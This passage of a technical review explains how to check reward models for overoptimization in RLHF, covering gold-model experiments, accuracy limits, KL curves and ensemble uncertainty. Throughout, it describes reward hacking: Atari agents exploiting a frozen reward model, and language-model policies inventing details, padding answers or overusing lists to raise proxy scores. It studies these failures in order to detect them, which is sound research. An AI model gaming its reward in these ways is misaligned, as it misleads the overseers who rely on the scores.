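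Frick and colleagues compared the votes with measures taken before training and found that pairwise accuracy on human comparisons was the best predictor. Using each reward model's accuracy in its worst category, instead of its average, raised the correlation to 0.80, possibly because training exploits any weak area. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots predicted almost nothing about the policy it would produce. Scores on the first RewardBench, from 2024, correlated negatively with the votes.

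With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.96, and it was the best of many correlations calculated. DPO also learns from a fixed set of responses, so the experiment did not test what happens when a policy keeps producing new kinds of response during training.

### Why equal accuracy can lead to different choices

If a reward model's errors were independent, bell-shaped noise added to bell-shaped true rewards, accuracy alone would determine how much of a gain in score is real. Wen and colleagues derive this relationship as an integral, which simplifies to

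real share of the gain = sin²(π(A − ½)),

where A is pairwise accuracy. An accuracy of 75% means that half of any gain is real, and 85% means that about 79% is. Some of their reward models departed from this pattern. With one gold model, the true reward hardly fell as selection became stronger. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracy.

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrong ordering equally, whether the difference in quality is trivial or serious. It also ignores the size of the scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that applying any increasing function to the scores leaves pairwise error unchanged.

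Suppose a policy has 100 equally likely responses to a prompt, with true rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Reward model A ranks them correctly except that it reverses the order within each group of three neighbours, starting from the top. Reward model B puts the worst response first and ranks the rest correctly. Each makes 99 mistakes among the 4,950 possible pairs, so both are 98% accurate. The table shows the average true reward of the responses each model selects.

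| Responses drawn (n) | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

B picks the worst response whenever it is among the n drawn, which happens 4% of the time at n = 4 and 92% of the time at n = 256. In a test of 1,000 random pairs, B would make about 20 mistakes, all involving that response. A developer who read those mistakes would see the problem, but B's accuracy would be the same as A's.

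Less contrived errors can have a similar effect. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers bell-shaped score distributions in which correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. Suppose correct answers average 1.5 points more, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The reward model then scores the correct answer higher in 80% of pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer. By the paper's approximation, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores as high as the highest-scoring correct one at around n = 90. If both kinds of answer had a standard deviation of about 1.27, accuracy would still be 80%, but more samples would keep helping.

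Optimization relies on the highest-scoring responses, which are rare in an ordinary test set. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate that in best-of-64 selection about half of the chosen responses come from the top 1% by score. Accuracy can be low among the best responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested scoring by written criteria on pairs of high-quality responses and found that it matched the reference judge's preference in only 40% to 49% of them, depending on how the researchers refined the criteria.

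In practice, however, Gui and colleagues found few serious failures among the top-scoring responses. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and the only failures were in code generation. A measure based only on the top-scoring responses and ordinary ranking accuracy were about equally good at predicting where limiting n would help.

The test responses also usually come from policies other than the one being scored. RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models, and training can lead a policy to write in ways that none of them did. Wen and colleagues' result does not rule out this problem, because their test responses came from the model before they optimized it.

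### Why accuracy gaps do not certify a judge in a new domain

Some AI judges give a probability that an answer is correct. A developer can calibrate these probabilities on labelled answers from one domain, then use the judge in another. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked if the *accuracy gap* shows whether the calibration still works in the second domain. The accuracy gap is the difference between the two domains in the share of answers that are correct, not in the judge's pairwise accuracy.

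The accuracy gap between two domains, meaning the difference in the share of correct answers, cannot show whether a judge stays calibrated. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%, and these probabilities are right in the first domain. In a second domain the judge gives the same probabilities, but 75% of the low-rated answers are correct and only 25% of the high-rated ones. Half the answers are correct in both domains, so the accuracy gap is zero, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 50 percentage points.

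In tests on eight domains, the correlation between the gap and the harm or benefit of carrying over an adjustment was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical test that can prove that an adjustment has failed, but not that it has worked. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain, the test detected only 13% of the failures.

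Readjusting the judge with a few labels worked better. A one-parameter adjustment based on 16 labels from the new domain made the raw probabilities worse in 9% of cases. The same kind of adjustment carried over from the old domain made them worse in 13%, and a two-parameter version in 34%. Most of the judges were small, and each domain had only 40 questions. Without any labels from the new domain, no method can guarantee good calibration, because two domains can look identical until someone checks which answers are correct.

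### What a failed or passed test justifies

If accuracy is close to 50% on comparisons between responses like those a policy will produce, and the labels are sound, a developer has good reason not to use the reward model to select or train on those responses. But the result does not show whether the reward model overrates or underrates the policy, so it cannot explain why a particular score fell.

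A reward model with modest accuracy on single pairs can still rank policies well. In Frick and colleagues' data, Athene-RM-70B agreed with 67% of individual human votes, but its ranking of 20 chatbots had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. Averaging over many comparisons cancels errors that favour no particular chatbot, but not errors that a policy has learned to exploit.

Passing the test supports using a reward model to choose among a few responses of the kind tested, but it guarantees almost nothing. Viola (2026) calculates in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* that, with accuracy A, K candidates per prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, the average loss compared with always choosing the best candidate is (1 − A) · K(K − 1)/2 in the worst case. Limiting this loss to 0.05 requires 99.5% accuracy for five candidates and 99.96% for sixteen. Actual losses are usually far smaller, as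 the correlation of 0.87 on RewardBench 2 suggests.

Even perfect pairwise accuracy does not guarantee that average scores will rank two policies correctly. Viola proves this for any measure that only compares candidates on the same task. Suppose policy X earns true rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 on two prompts, and policy Y earns 0.5 on both. A reward model scores X at 0.6 and 0.1, and Y at 0.5 on both. It ranks the policies correctly on each prompt but gives X a lower average than Y (0.35 against 0.50), although X's true average is higher (0.65 against 0.50). To find such an error, an evaluator needs ratings of the quality of each policy's own responses as well as comparisons between them.

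## Testing with a known answer: gold reward models

To measure a reward model's error on a new policy, researchers need the true reward of that policy's responses. They can get it by choosing a task where they already know the true reward. They train a reward model on labels derived from the true reward, optimize a policy against that model, and compare the model's scores for the policy's responses with the true rewards.

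In language model experiments, the known reward usually comes from a gold reward model, and the reward model being tested is a proxy trained on the gold model's labels. An earlier version of the method used video game scores as the known reward.

### A frozen reward model for Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine Atari games without giving them the game score as a reward. They trained a reward model on comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds, and trained the agents to maximize its output. In most runs a program labelled the comparisons using the points earned in each clip, so the game score was the true reward.

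Labelling normally continued throughout training, for up to 6,800 comparisons, so the reward model kept learning from the agent's latest play. Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents trained with continued labelling, because it had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but that earned few points. Leike and colleagues reproduce a training curve in which the reward model's score rises while the game score collapses.

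The frozen reward models had looked accurate beforehand. In most of the games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model's output roughly tracked the game score when the agent trained alongside it played. But that test covered only that agent's kind of play. Leike and colleagues argue that a reward model must also be accurate in situations the agent has never visited, so that it steers the agent towards good ones and away from bad ones.

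Knowing the game score also helped Ibarz and colleagues find out why an agent played badly. When a program supplied the labels, either the reward model had failed to learn the game score or the agent had failed to maximize the reward model's output. With human labels, the cause could also be labelling mistakes or a difference between what the labeller wanted and what the game rewarded. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers penalized dying, which the game score does not, and the resulting reward model matched the score poorly. To measure the effect of mistakes alone, the team added errors to the program's labels at a known rate.

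Agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen. When labelling continued, the labeller could mark down an exploit once it became common in the agent's play. Even then, the game score sometimes fell for a while as the reward model's output rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

### A gold reward model for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the same idea to language models, where no game score exists. They proceeded in five steps:

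1. They chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model. It came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained on human preferences.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The response with the higher gold score always won, however small the difference.
3. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
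4. They optimized policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning with PPO.
5. They scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

Since reward models have no fixed zero, Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero. They also scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1 and rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's preference probabilities. The reward-model error is then the proxy score minus the gold score.

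One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When choosing from 10 responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. When choosing from 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

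### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is convenient because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. When a policy has changed only slightly, doubling the change roughly doubles the gain in score but quadruples the divergence. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: R = d(α − β · d)

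reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · log d).

The coefficient α measures the initial benefit of optimization, and β measures how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at d = α/β = 5. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores grow roughly in line with d, though no simple formula fitted them well. For illustration, the table assumes the proxy score equals d.

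| d | KL divergence | Responses drawn (n) | Proxy score | Gold score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 4.0 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 | 5.00 |

At the peak, half of the proxy's gain is real and half is error. At d = 5 the whole gain is error, and the selected responses are no better than the starting policy's. The proxy score rises steadily throughout, so a developer cannot use it to find the peak.

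Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also predicted gold scores up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10.

The fall in the gold score suggests that the proxy's errors are not just independent, normally distributed noise, because a fixed share of every gain in the proxy score would then be real. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses becoming unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy might keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stopped helping.

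### What changes the curves

Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores. The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed and the improvement came from a smaller β.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Weak evidence suggested that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data.

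Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. Their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Policy size mattered more in a later experiment on story writing. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies using judges that pick the better of two stories. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating after about 130 training steps, and the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320. Two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run, at about 460 steps. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, or they may just change more with each step.

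Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without a KL penalty. When they added one, it raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, so its effect on the gold score was like ending training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also used the reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh labels. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, the estimated gain in the final gold score is β · d · log k. With β = 0.2, d = 5 and four rounds, the gain is about 1.4. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

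### Why KL divergence cannot compare optimization methods

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and later fell at much larger KL divergences with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning builds each change to the policy on the previous ones, and without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

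With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula for best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, while the one for reinforcement learning peaks at about 3,000. The real coefficients differ between the methods, so these figures only illustrate the difference in shape. A KL limit found using best-of-n could therefore stop reinforcement learning far too early.

The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

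### Plateaus and collapses in newer experiments

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged the scores of two gold models. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The average gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, while the proxy score kept rising. By the end of training, the gold score had gained 41% to 66% less than the proxy score, depending on the policy and proxy. This gap was smaller for proxies trained on more data. In best-of-64 selection, it fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000.

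Wang and colleagues also trained the same policy against two proxies, one built from a Qwen model and the other from a Llama model. Both proxies were 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons. The researchers then asked each trained policy ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist.

| Policy | Invented details about things that do not exist | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
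|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83% | 10% |
| Trained against the Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% |
| Trained against the Llama proxy | 17% | 67% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, while the Llama proxy favoured responses that explained how to look up the answer. Although the two reward models were equally accurate, their different errors pushed the same starting policy in opposite directions.

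Some recent experiments still show the gold score falling. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports this for rewards based on written grading criteria. On a medical test unlike the training tasks, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

### How far a policy can move for a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the attainable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed.

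They derive this from a simplified model in which responses have independent, bell-shaped gold rewards with standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. They prove that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula combines two limits on how much a policy can gain. The first is σ√(2K), for a policy that moves by at most K from its starting point. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit any given prompt. The policy can at best choose the top response among those, and the best of 2pM draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the bound for large datasets and budgets.

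Suppose p is 0.001. With 3,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 1.9, so a KL divergence above 1.9 can't raise the bound. A KL divergence of 1.9 corresponds to choosing from about 18 responses. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 6.4, or about 1,600 responses. With this hundredfold increase in data, the largest possible gain rises only from about 2.0σ to 3.6σ.

When data is the limiting factor, doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful KL divergence by at most 0.69. For best-of-n, doubling the data therefore justifies roughly doubling n. Increasing the divergence further brings no benefit in the simplified model, and in practice risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

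To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score each could reach by choosing from up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For the smallest proxy, curves based on √(log M) and log M fitted these peaks almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. Curves based on √M and M explained 80% and 57%. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) over log M.

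The evidence for very slow growth is therefore strong, but the formula does not give a safe KL divergence for a real system, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The theoretical model also assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it, whereas real reward models generalize. If none of the compared responses suited a new kind of prompt, the theoretical model would allow no gain. Aouad and colleagues tested only methods that select or reweight the starting policy's responses, and they list policy training and human preferences as future work.

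### Rehearsing a check

In these experiments the gold score is the true reward by definition, so researchers can exactly separate a change in the policy from an error in the reward model.

A developer can use a gold reward model to test a check before relying on it where there are no gold scores. The check could be an accuracy threshold, a limit on KL divergence or a measure of disagreement in an ensemble, which researchers have already tested with gold models. The developer trains a proxy reward model on gold labels, produces a range of policies and runs the check without using the gold scores. The developer then compares the check's warnings with the gold scores to see which were correct.

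Suppose the developer tests 40 policies and counts a change in average error of more than 0.2 as serious. The results might be:

| | Serious error | No serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 4 |
| No alarm | 2 | 26 |

The check missed 2 of the 10 serious errors and raised false alarms for 4 of the 30 other policies. Because there were only 10 serious errors, the estimated detection rate of 80% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%.

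The value of an alarm also depends on how common serious errors are. Suppose they affect 5% of the policies a developer evaluates in practice. Among 1,000 policies, the check would catch 40 of the 50 serious errors and raise about 127 false alarms. About a quarter of its alarms would be correct, compared with two-thirds in the rehearsal.

The test policies should include some that have become worse while the proxy stayed accurate. Otherwise, a check that only detects bad policies would seem to detect reward-model errors. The developer should also optimize the test policies with the method they will use in practice, since a KL limit that works for best-of-n may fail for reinforcement learning. Choosing the thresholds in advance prevents the developer from fitting them to the results. Wang and colleagues, for example, fixed their measures and decision rules before each experiment and recorded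 every later change.

### Whether a gold model is a good substitute for people

A gold model is a neural network and makes its own mistakes. In the riddle about holes and water, it scored a wrong answer about a pothole at 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48. This doesn't affect the calculations within the experiment, where the gold score is the truth by definition, but it matters if the proxy learns to predict the gold model more easily than a real reward model learns to predict people.

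Shared pretraining could lead the proxy and gold models to make the same errors. Gao and colleagues built all their reward models from the GPT-3 family and warn that correlated errors might keep their results from transferring to real settings. If the proxy overrates a policy by 0.5 and the gold model overrates it by 0.3 for the same reason, the experiment will show an error of only 0.2. A check that seems reliable when tested against a gold model might then miss errors that people would notice.

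Optimization also moves the policy's outputs outside the gold model's training data. The policy isn't trained on the gold scores, so training does not directly push it to exploit mistakes that only the gold model makes. Mistakes that the gold model shares with the proxy are more dangerous, because training rewards outputs that exploit them and the gold scores don't reveal them.

The experiment by Raychev and colleagues shows how much a conclusion can depend on the gold model. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and agreed with 79% of labels derived from readers' votes on human-written stories. All the judges and policies came from the same Qwen3 family. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict predicted the gold model's choices better than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight comparisons, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak gold rating.

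The gold model also answered directly, which might have favoured policies trained with judges of that kind. Policies could earn high gold ratings with repetitive writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy at its peak began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger Qwen3 judge to compare stories from the two kinds of policy, and it preferred the direct judge's policy in only 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the advantage.

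They suggest that judges may fall back on the preferences of their original models on unfamiliar stories. If so, the gold model and the direct judges might agree because they share an origin rather than because the stories are good. To test this, they propose comparing the gold model's verdicts with those of its original version on human stories and on stories from early and late in training.

### Noisy labels and independent gold models

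Gold models also give more consistent labels than people, which can hide overoptimization. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) replaced human annotators with prompted language models, and random label noise accounted for most of the overoptimization in best-of-n selection. Flipping 25% of the labels caused overoptimization, but flipping 17.5% did not. Gao and colleagues saw clear overoptimization without any label noise, so noise is not always necessary.

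Researchers can add noise by drawing each label at random from the gold model's preference probabilities. When Aouad and colleagues did this, 33.6% of the labels changed. The peak gold scores still fitted their formula well, though slightly less closely. Random noise does not reproduce mistakes that many people share, such as choosing a response that only appears to do what they asked.

Choosing a gold model from a different family than the proxy reduces the risk that they share errors. Aouad and colleagues paired a Llama-based gold model with Qwen-based proxies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) did the same for its smaller Qwen and Pythia models. For larger models, it used GPT-4.1 nano as the gold model because the gold model should be more capable than the proxy.

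Wang and colleagues used two gold models from different families, Qwen and Llama, which agreed on 91.4% of 444 response pairs. Judges from two other model families agreed with the gold models' combined verdict on 85% to 87% of the pairs they decided. This agreement makes the results less likely to depend on one model's peculiarities, though judges from different families can still share mistakes.

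Wang and colleagues also tested whether a policy could more easily exploit a proxy from its own family. Even before optimization, such proxies overrated the policy's responses by about 0.1 standard deviations more than other proxies did, but this gap did not grow with training. At equal KL divergence, error made up about the same share of the proxy's gain whether or not the proxy came from the policy's family, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −10 to +10 percentage points. This is reassuring about using a proxy from the policy's family, but the experiment did not test whether using a gold model from the proxy's family hides errors.

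### Checkable answers and split human data

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that reference answers can replace the gold model for mathematics problems. Reference answers do not have the proxy's bias toward confident or well-formatted text, but they measure only correctness. A check that works on mathematics may therefore still fail on advice or essays, where people disagree about what makes a response good.

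Developers can also keep human labels and use a second reward model as a partial substitute for the truth. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized policies against the first model and scored them with both.

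The two reward models agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave the policy a higher average score than the second, which suggests the policy had learned to exploit the first model's particular errors. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

The gap between the two scores measures only the difference between the two models' errors, so any error they share cancels out. Models trained on two halves of the same dataset are likely to share errors, and Bai and colleagues warn that their experiment is inconclusive for this reason. In one of their examples, the reward models scored a polished but inaccurate explanation of American elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance, which is the kind of error both models could share.

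A growing gap is therefore good evidence that at least one reward model has become less accurate on the policy's responses, but a small gap does not show that either is accurate. Bai and colleagues describe a more rigorous test, in which people compare responses from policies saved at different points in training and the developer checks whether their preferences match the reward model's scores. Bai and colleagues also used split data because new human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect.

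## Reward-model ensembles and other uncertainty estimates

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained for the same task, like the two that Bai and colleagues trained on halves of their data. If the members give a response different scores, at least one of them is wrong, and a developer can see this without new human labels. The check is useful only if members tend to disagree more on the responses they score wrongly.

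### Too little data or divided opinion

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that can affect a reward model's prediction of which of two responses people prefer. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, while *aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the labels. For example, if half of people like brief answers and half like detailed ones, more comparisons will not move the prediction away from 50%. A check for unfamiliar inputs needs to measure epistemic uncertainty.

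A single reward model's prediction of 50% could reflect either kind, but an ensemble can separate them. If p is a member's predicted probability that people prefer the first response, the standard decomposition in *RewardUQ* gives

total variance = variance of p across members + average of p(1 − p).

The first term measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data, and the second measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from disagreement among people. If every member predicts 50%, the terms are 0 and 0.25, so all the estimated uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the terms are 0.16 and 0.09. Most of the uncertainty is then epistemic, and a few more labels could reduce it.

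Some reward models predict both a score and a variance for each response. This variance usually represents noise in people's preferences, so a small variance is not evidence that the response is similar to the training data.

### How to build an ensemble

Pretraining several language models from scratch and turning each into a reward model takes the most compute. Developers more often *fine-tune* several copies of one pretrained model, which means training them further on the human comparisons. The copies differ because each starts with a different random final layer and is trained on the data in a different order. Developers can also give each copy a different random sample of the comparisons, which is called bootstrapping.

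*RewardUQ* compares four cheaper methods:

- Several heads. One frozen language model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Twenty small networks, or heads, each convert the embedding into a score.
- Several adapters. Eight small sets of extra weights each modify the same language model throughout its layers, and each version gives its own score.
- Dropout. One model scores the response 20 times, each time with a different random part of the embedding set to zero.
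- A Bayesian last layer. One model has a single linear final layer, but the developer calculates a range of plausible weights for that layer instead of one best set.

For the first three methods, the ensemble's score r̄ is the mean of the K individual scores, and its uncertainty u is their standard deviation:

r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

u = √[((r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²) / (K − 1)].

For a Bayesian last layer, r̄ is the score from the best weights and u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the response's embedding. The matrix H records how the chosen and rejected responses differed in the training comparisons. For example, if the two responses in a pair never differed in their use of tables, the model cannot learn from the comparisons how much tables should count. A response with a table then gets a large u, provided the embedding represents tables.

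The confidence bounds are r̄ − λu and r̄ + λu, where the developer chooses λ. They also give bounds on a preference between two responses. If one response scores 2 and another scores 1, each with u = 0.25, then λ = 2 gives bounds of 1.5 to 2.5 and 0.5 to 1.5. The difference in scores is therefore between 0 and 2, so the probability that people prefer the first response is between 50% and 88%.

Small ensembles measure disagreement imprecisely. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the measured standard deviation with three members, and from 0.76 to 1.46 times with 20.

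### False disagreement from uncentred scores

Suppose three ensemble members score the same two responses to a prompt. The first member gives them 4 and 3, the second −4 and −5, and the third 9 and 8. All three prefer the first response by 1 point, but u, the sample standard deviation across members, is 6.6 for each response because the members' scores differ by additive constants. Subtracting each member's mean score for the two responses turns every pair into 0.5 and −0.5, which reduces u to zero.

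A developer testing a new policy should centre each ensemble member's scores by subtracting that member's mean score on responses from a reference policy. Subtracting its mean score on the new policy's own responses would make every member's average for that policy zero, which would hide any disagreement between members about how good the policy is.

### Errors that all members share

Suppose member i gives a response the score

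r_i = r* + b + e_i,

where r* is the true reward, b is an error that all members share, and e_i is the member's own error. The individual errors are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of s². The error of the ensemble's mean score is b plus the average of the individual errors. Averaging K independent errors divides their variance by K, so

expected squared error of the mean = b² + s²/K.

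The difference between two members' scores is e_i − e_j, because r* and b cancel. The expected value of u² is therefore s², however large b is.

Adding members reduces only the second term. If b is 0.5 and s is 1, the expected squared error is 1.25 for one reward model, 0.45 for five and 0.30 for twenty, and it can never fall below 0.25.

Suppose three ensemble members score a padded answer 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 when its true reward is −1. The mean is 2.1 and u is 0.1, so with λ = 2 the confidence bounds run from 1.9 to 2.3, even though the mean is 3.1 too high. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real example in which every member gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not answer the user. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore treats low disagreement as evidence that the judges are consistent with each other, not that they are correct.

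Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for the policy that maximizes an ensemble's mean score under a KL penalty. As the ensemble grows, this policy's true reward approaches that of the best policy for the average of all the reward models that the training process could produce. A large ensemble therefore leads to the ideal policy if that average equals the true reward, but the policy will exploit any shared error that remains in the average, however many members the ensemble has.

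The upper limit on the remaining gap is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of ensemble members, so quadrupling K halves the limit. But the limit also includes a factor that can be as large as e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute value a score can have and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With M = 1, this is about 109 when β is 0.5 and about 5 billion when β is 0.1. The theorem is therefore not a practical guide to how many ensemble members are needed when the KL penalty is weak. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test any ensembles.

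Choosing ensemble members from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that the errors of more than 350 language models were substantially correlated.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. If two judges both accept a statement and its negation, both must be wrong about the same one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts these shared contradictions to set a lower bound on shared error. Consistent shared errors produce no contradictions, so judges that always overrate padding could pass this test.

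### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving fine-tuned ensembles of reward models from one pretrained model to judge summaries. To measure error, they trained a separate reward model on all the human comparisons, treated its preference probabilities as the truth, and trained the ensembles on labels sampled from them. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

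Disagreement also failed to identify the most useful comparisons to label. Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and added the one with the most disagreement to the training data, until they had 4,096 training comparisons. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Yet the reward models' predicted probabilities were well calibrated on ordinary test data, so good calibration there does not show that disagreement will find errors.

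Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per size.

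The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point or less. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the chooser scored its choice higher than models from other runs did. Reward models from the same pretraining run therefore share errors that models from other runs can expose.

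Separate pretraining also produced better selections. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five built from the same pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble of five pretrained separately. The judge for these comparisons was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried a language model not trained on that data as the judge. Ensembles still did better than single models, but the new judge showed more overoptimization after reinforcement learning. The first judge probably shared some of the ensemble's errors.

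Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was weak, so disagreement did give some warning that the policy had changed. But even separately pretrained ensembles failed to prevent several kinds of exploitation:

- About 8% of the labelled assistant responses contained lists, but after training against the ensemble about half of the policy's responses did.
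- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the source text also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

Training against individual ensemble members led to similar changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can measure uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extend the same pattern too far. The researchers expect dropout to have the same weakness.

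### Which method and starting model to choose

*RewardUQ* tested its four methods on the first version of RewardBench after training on three sets of comparisons. It counts a prediction as confident if the confidence bounds of the two responses do not overlap. Its ranking score credits confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones.

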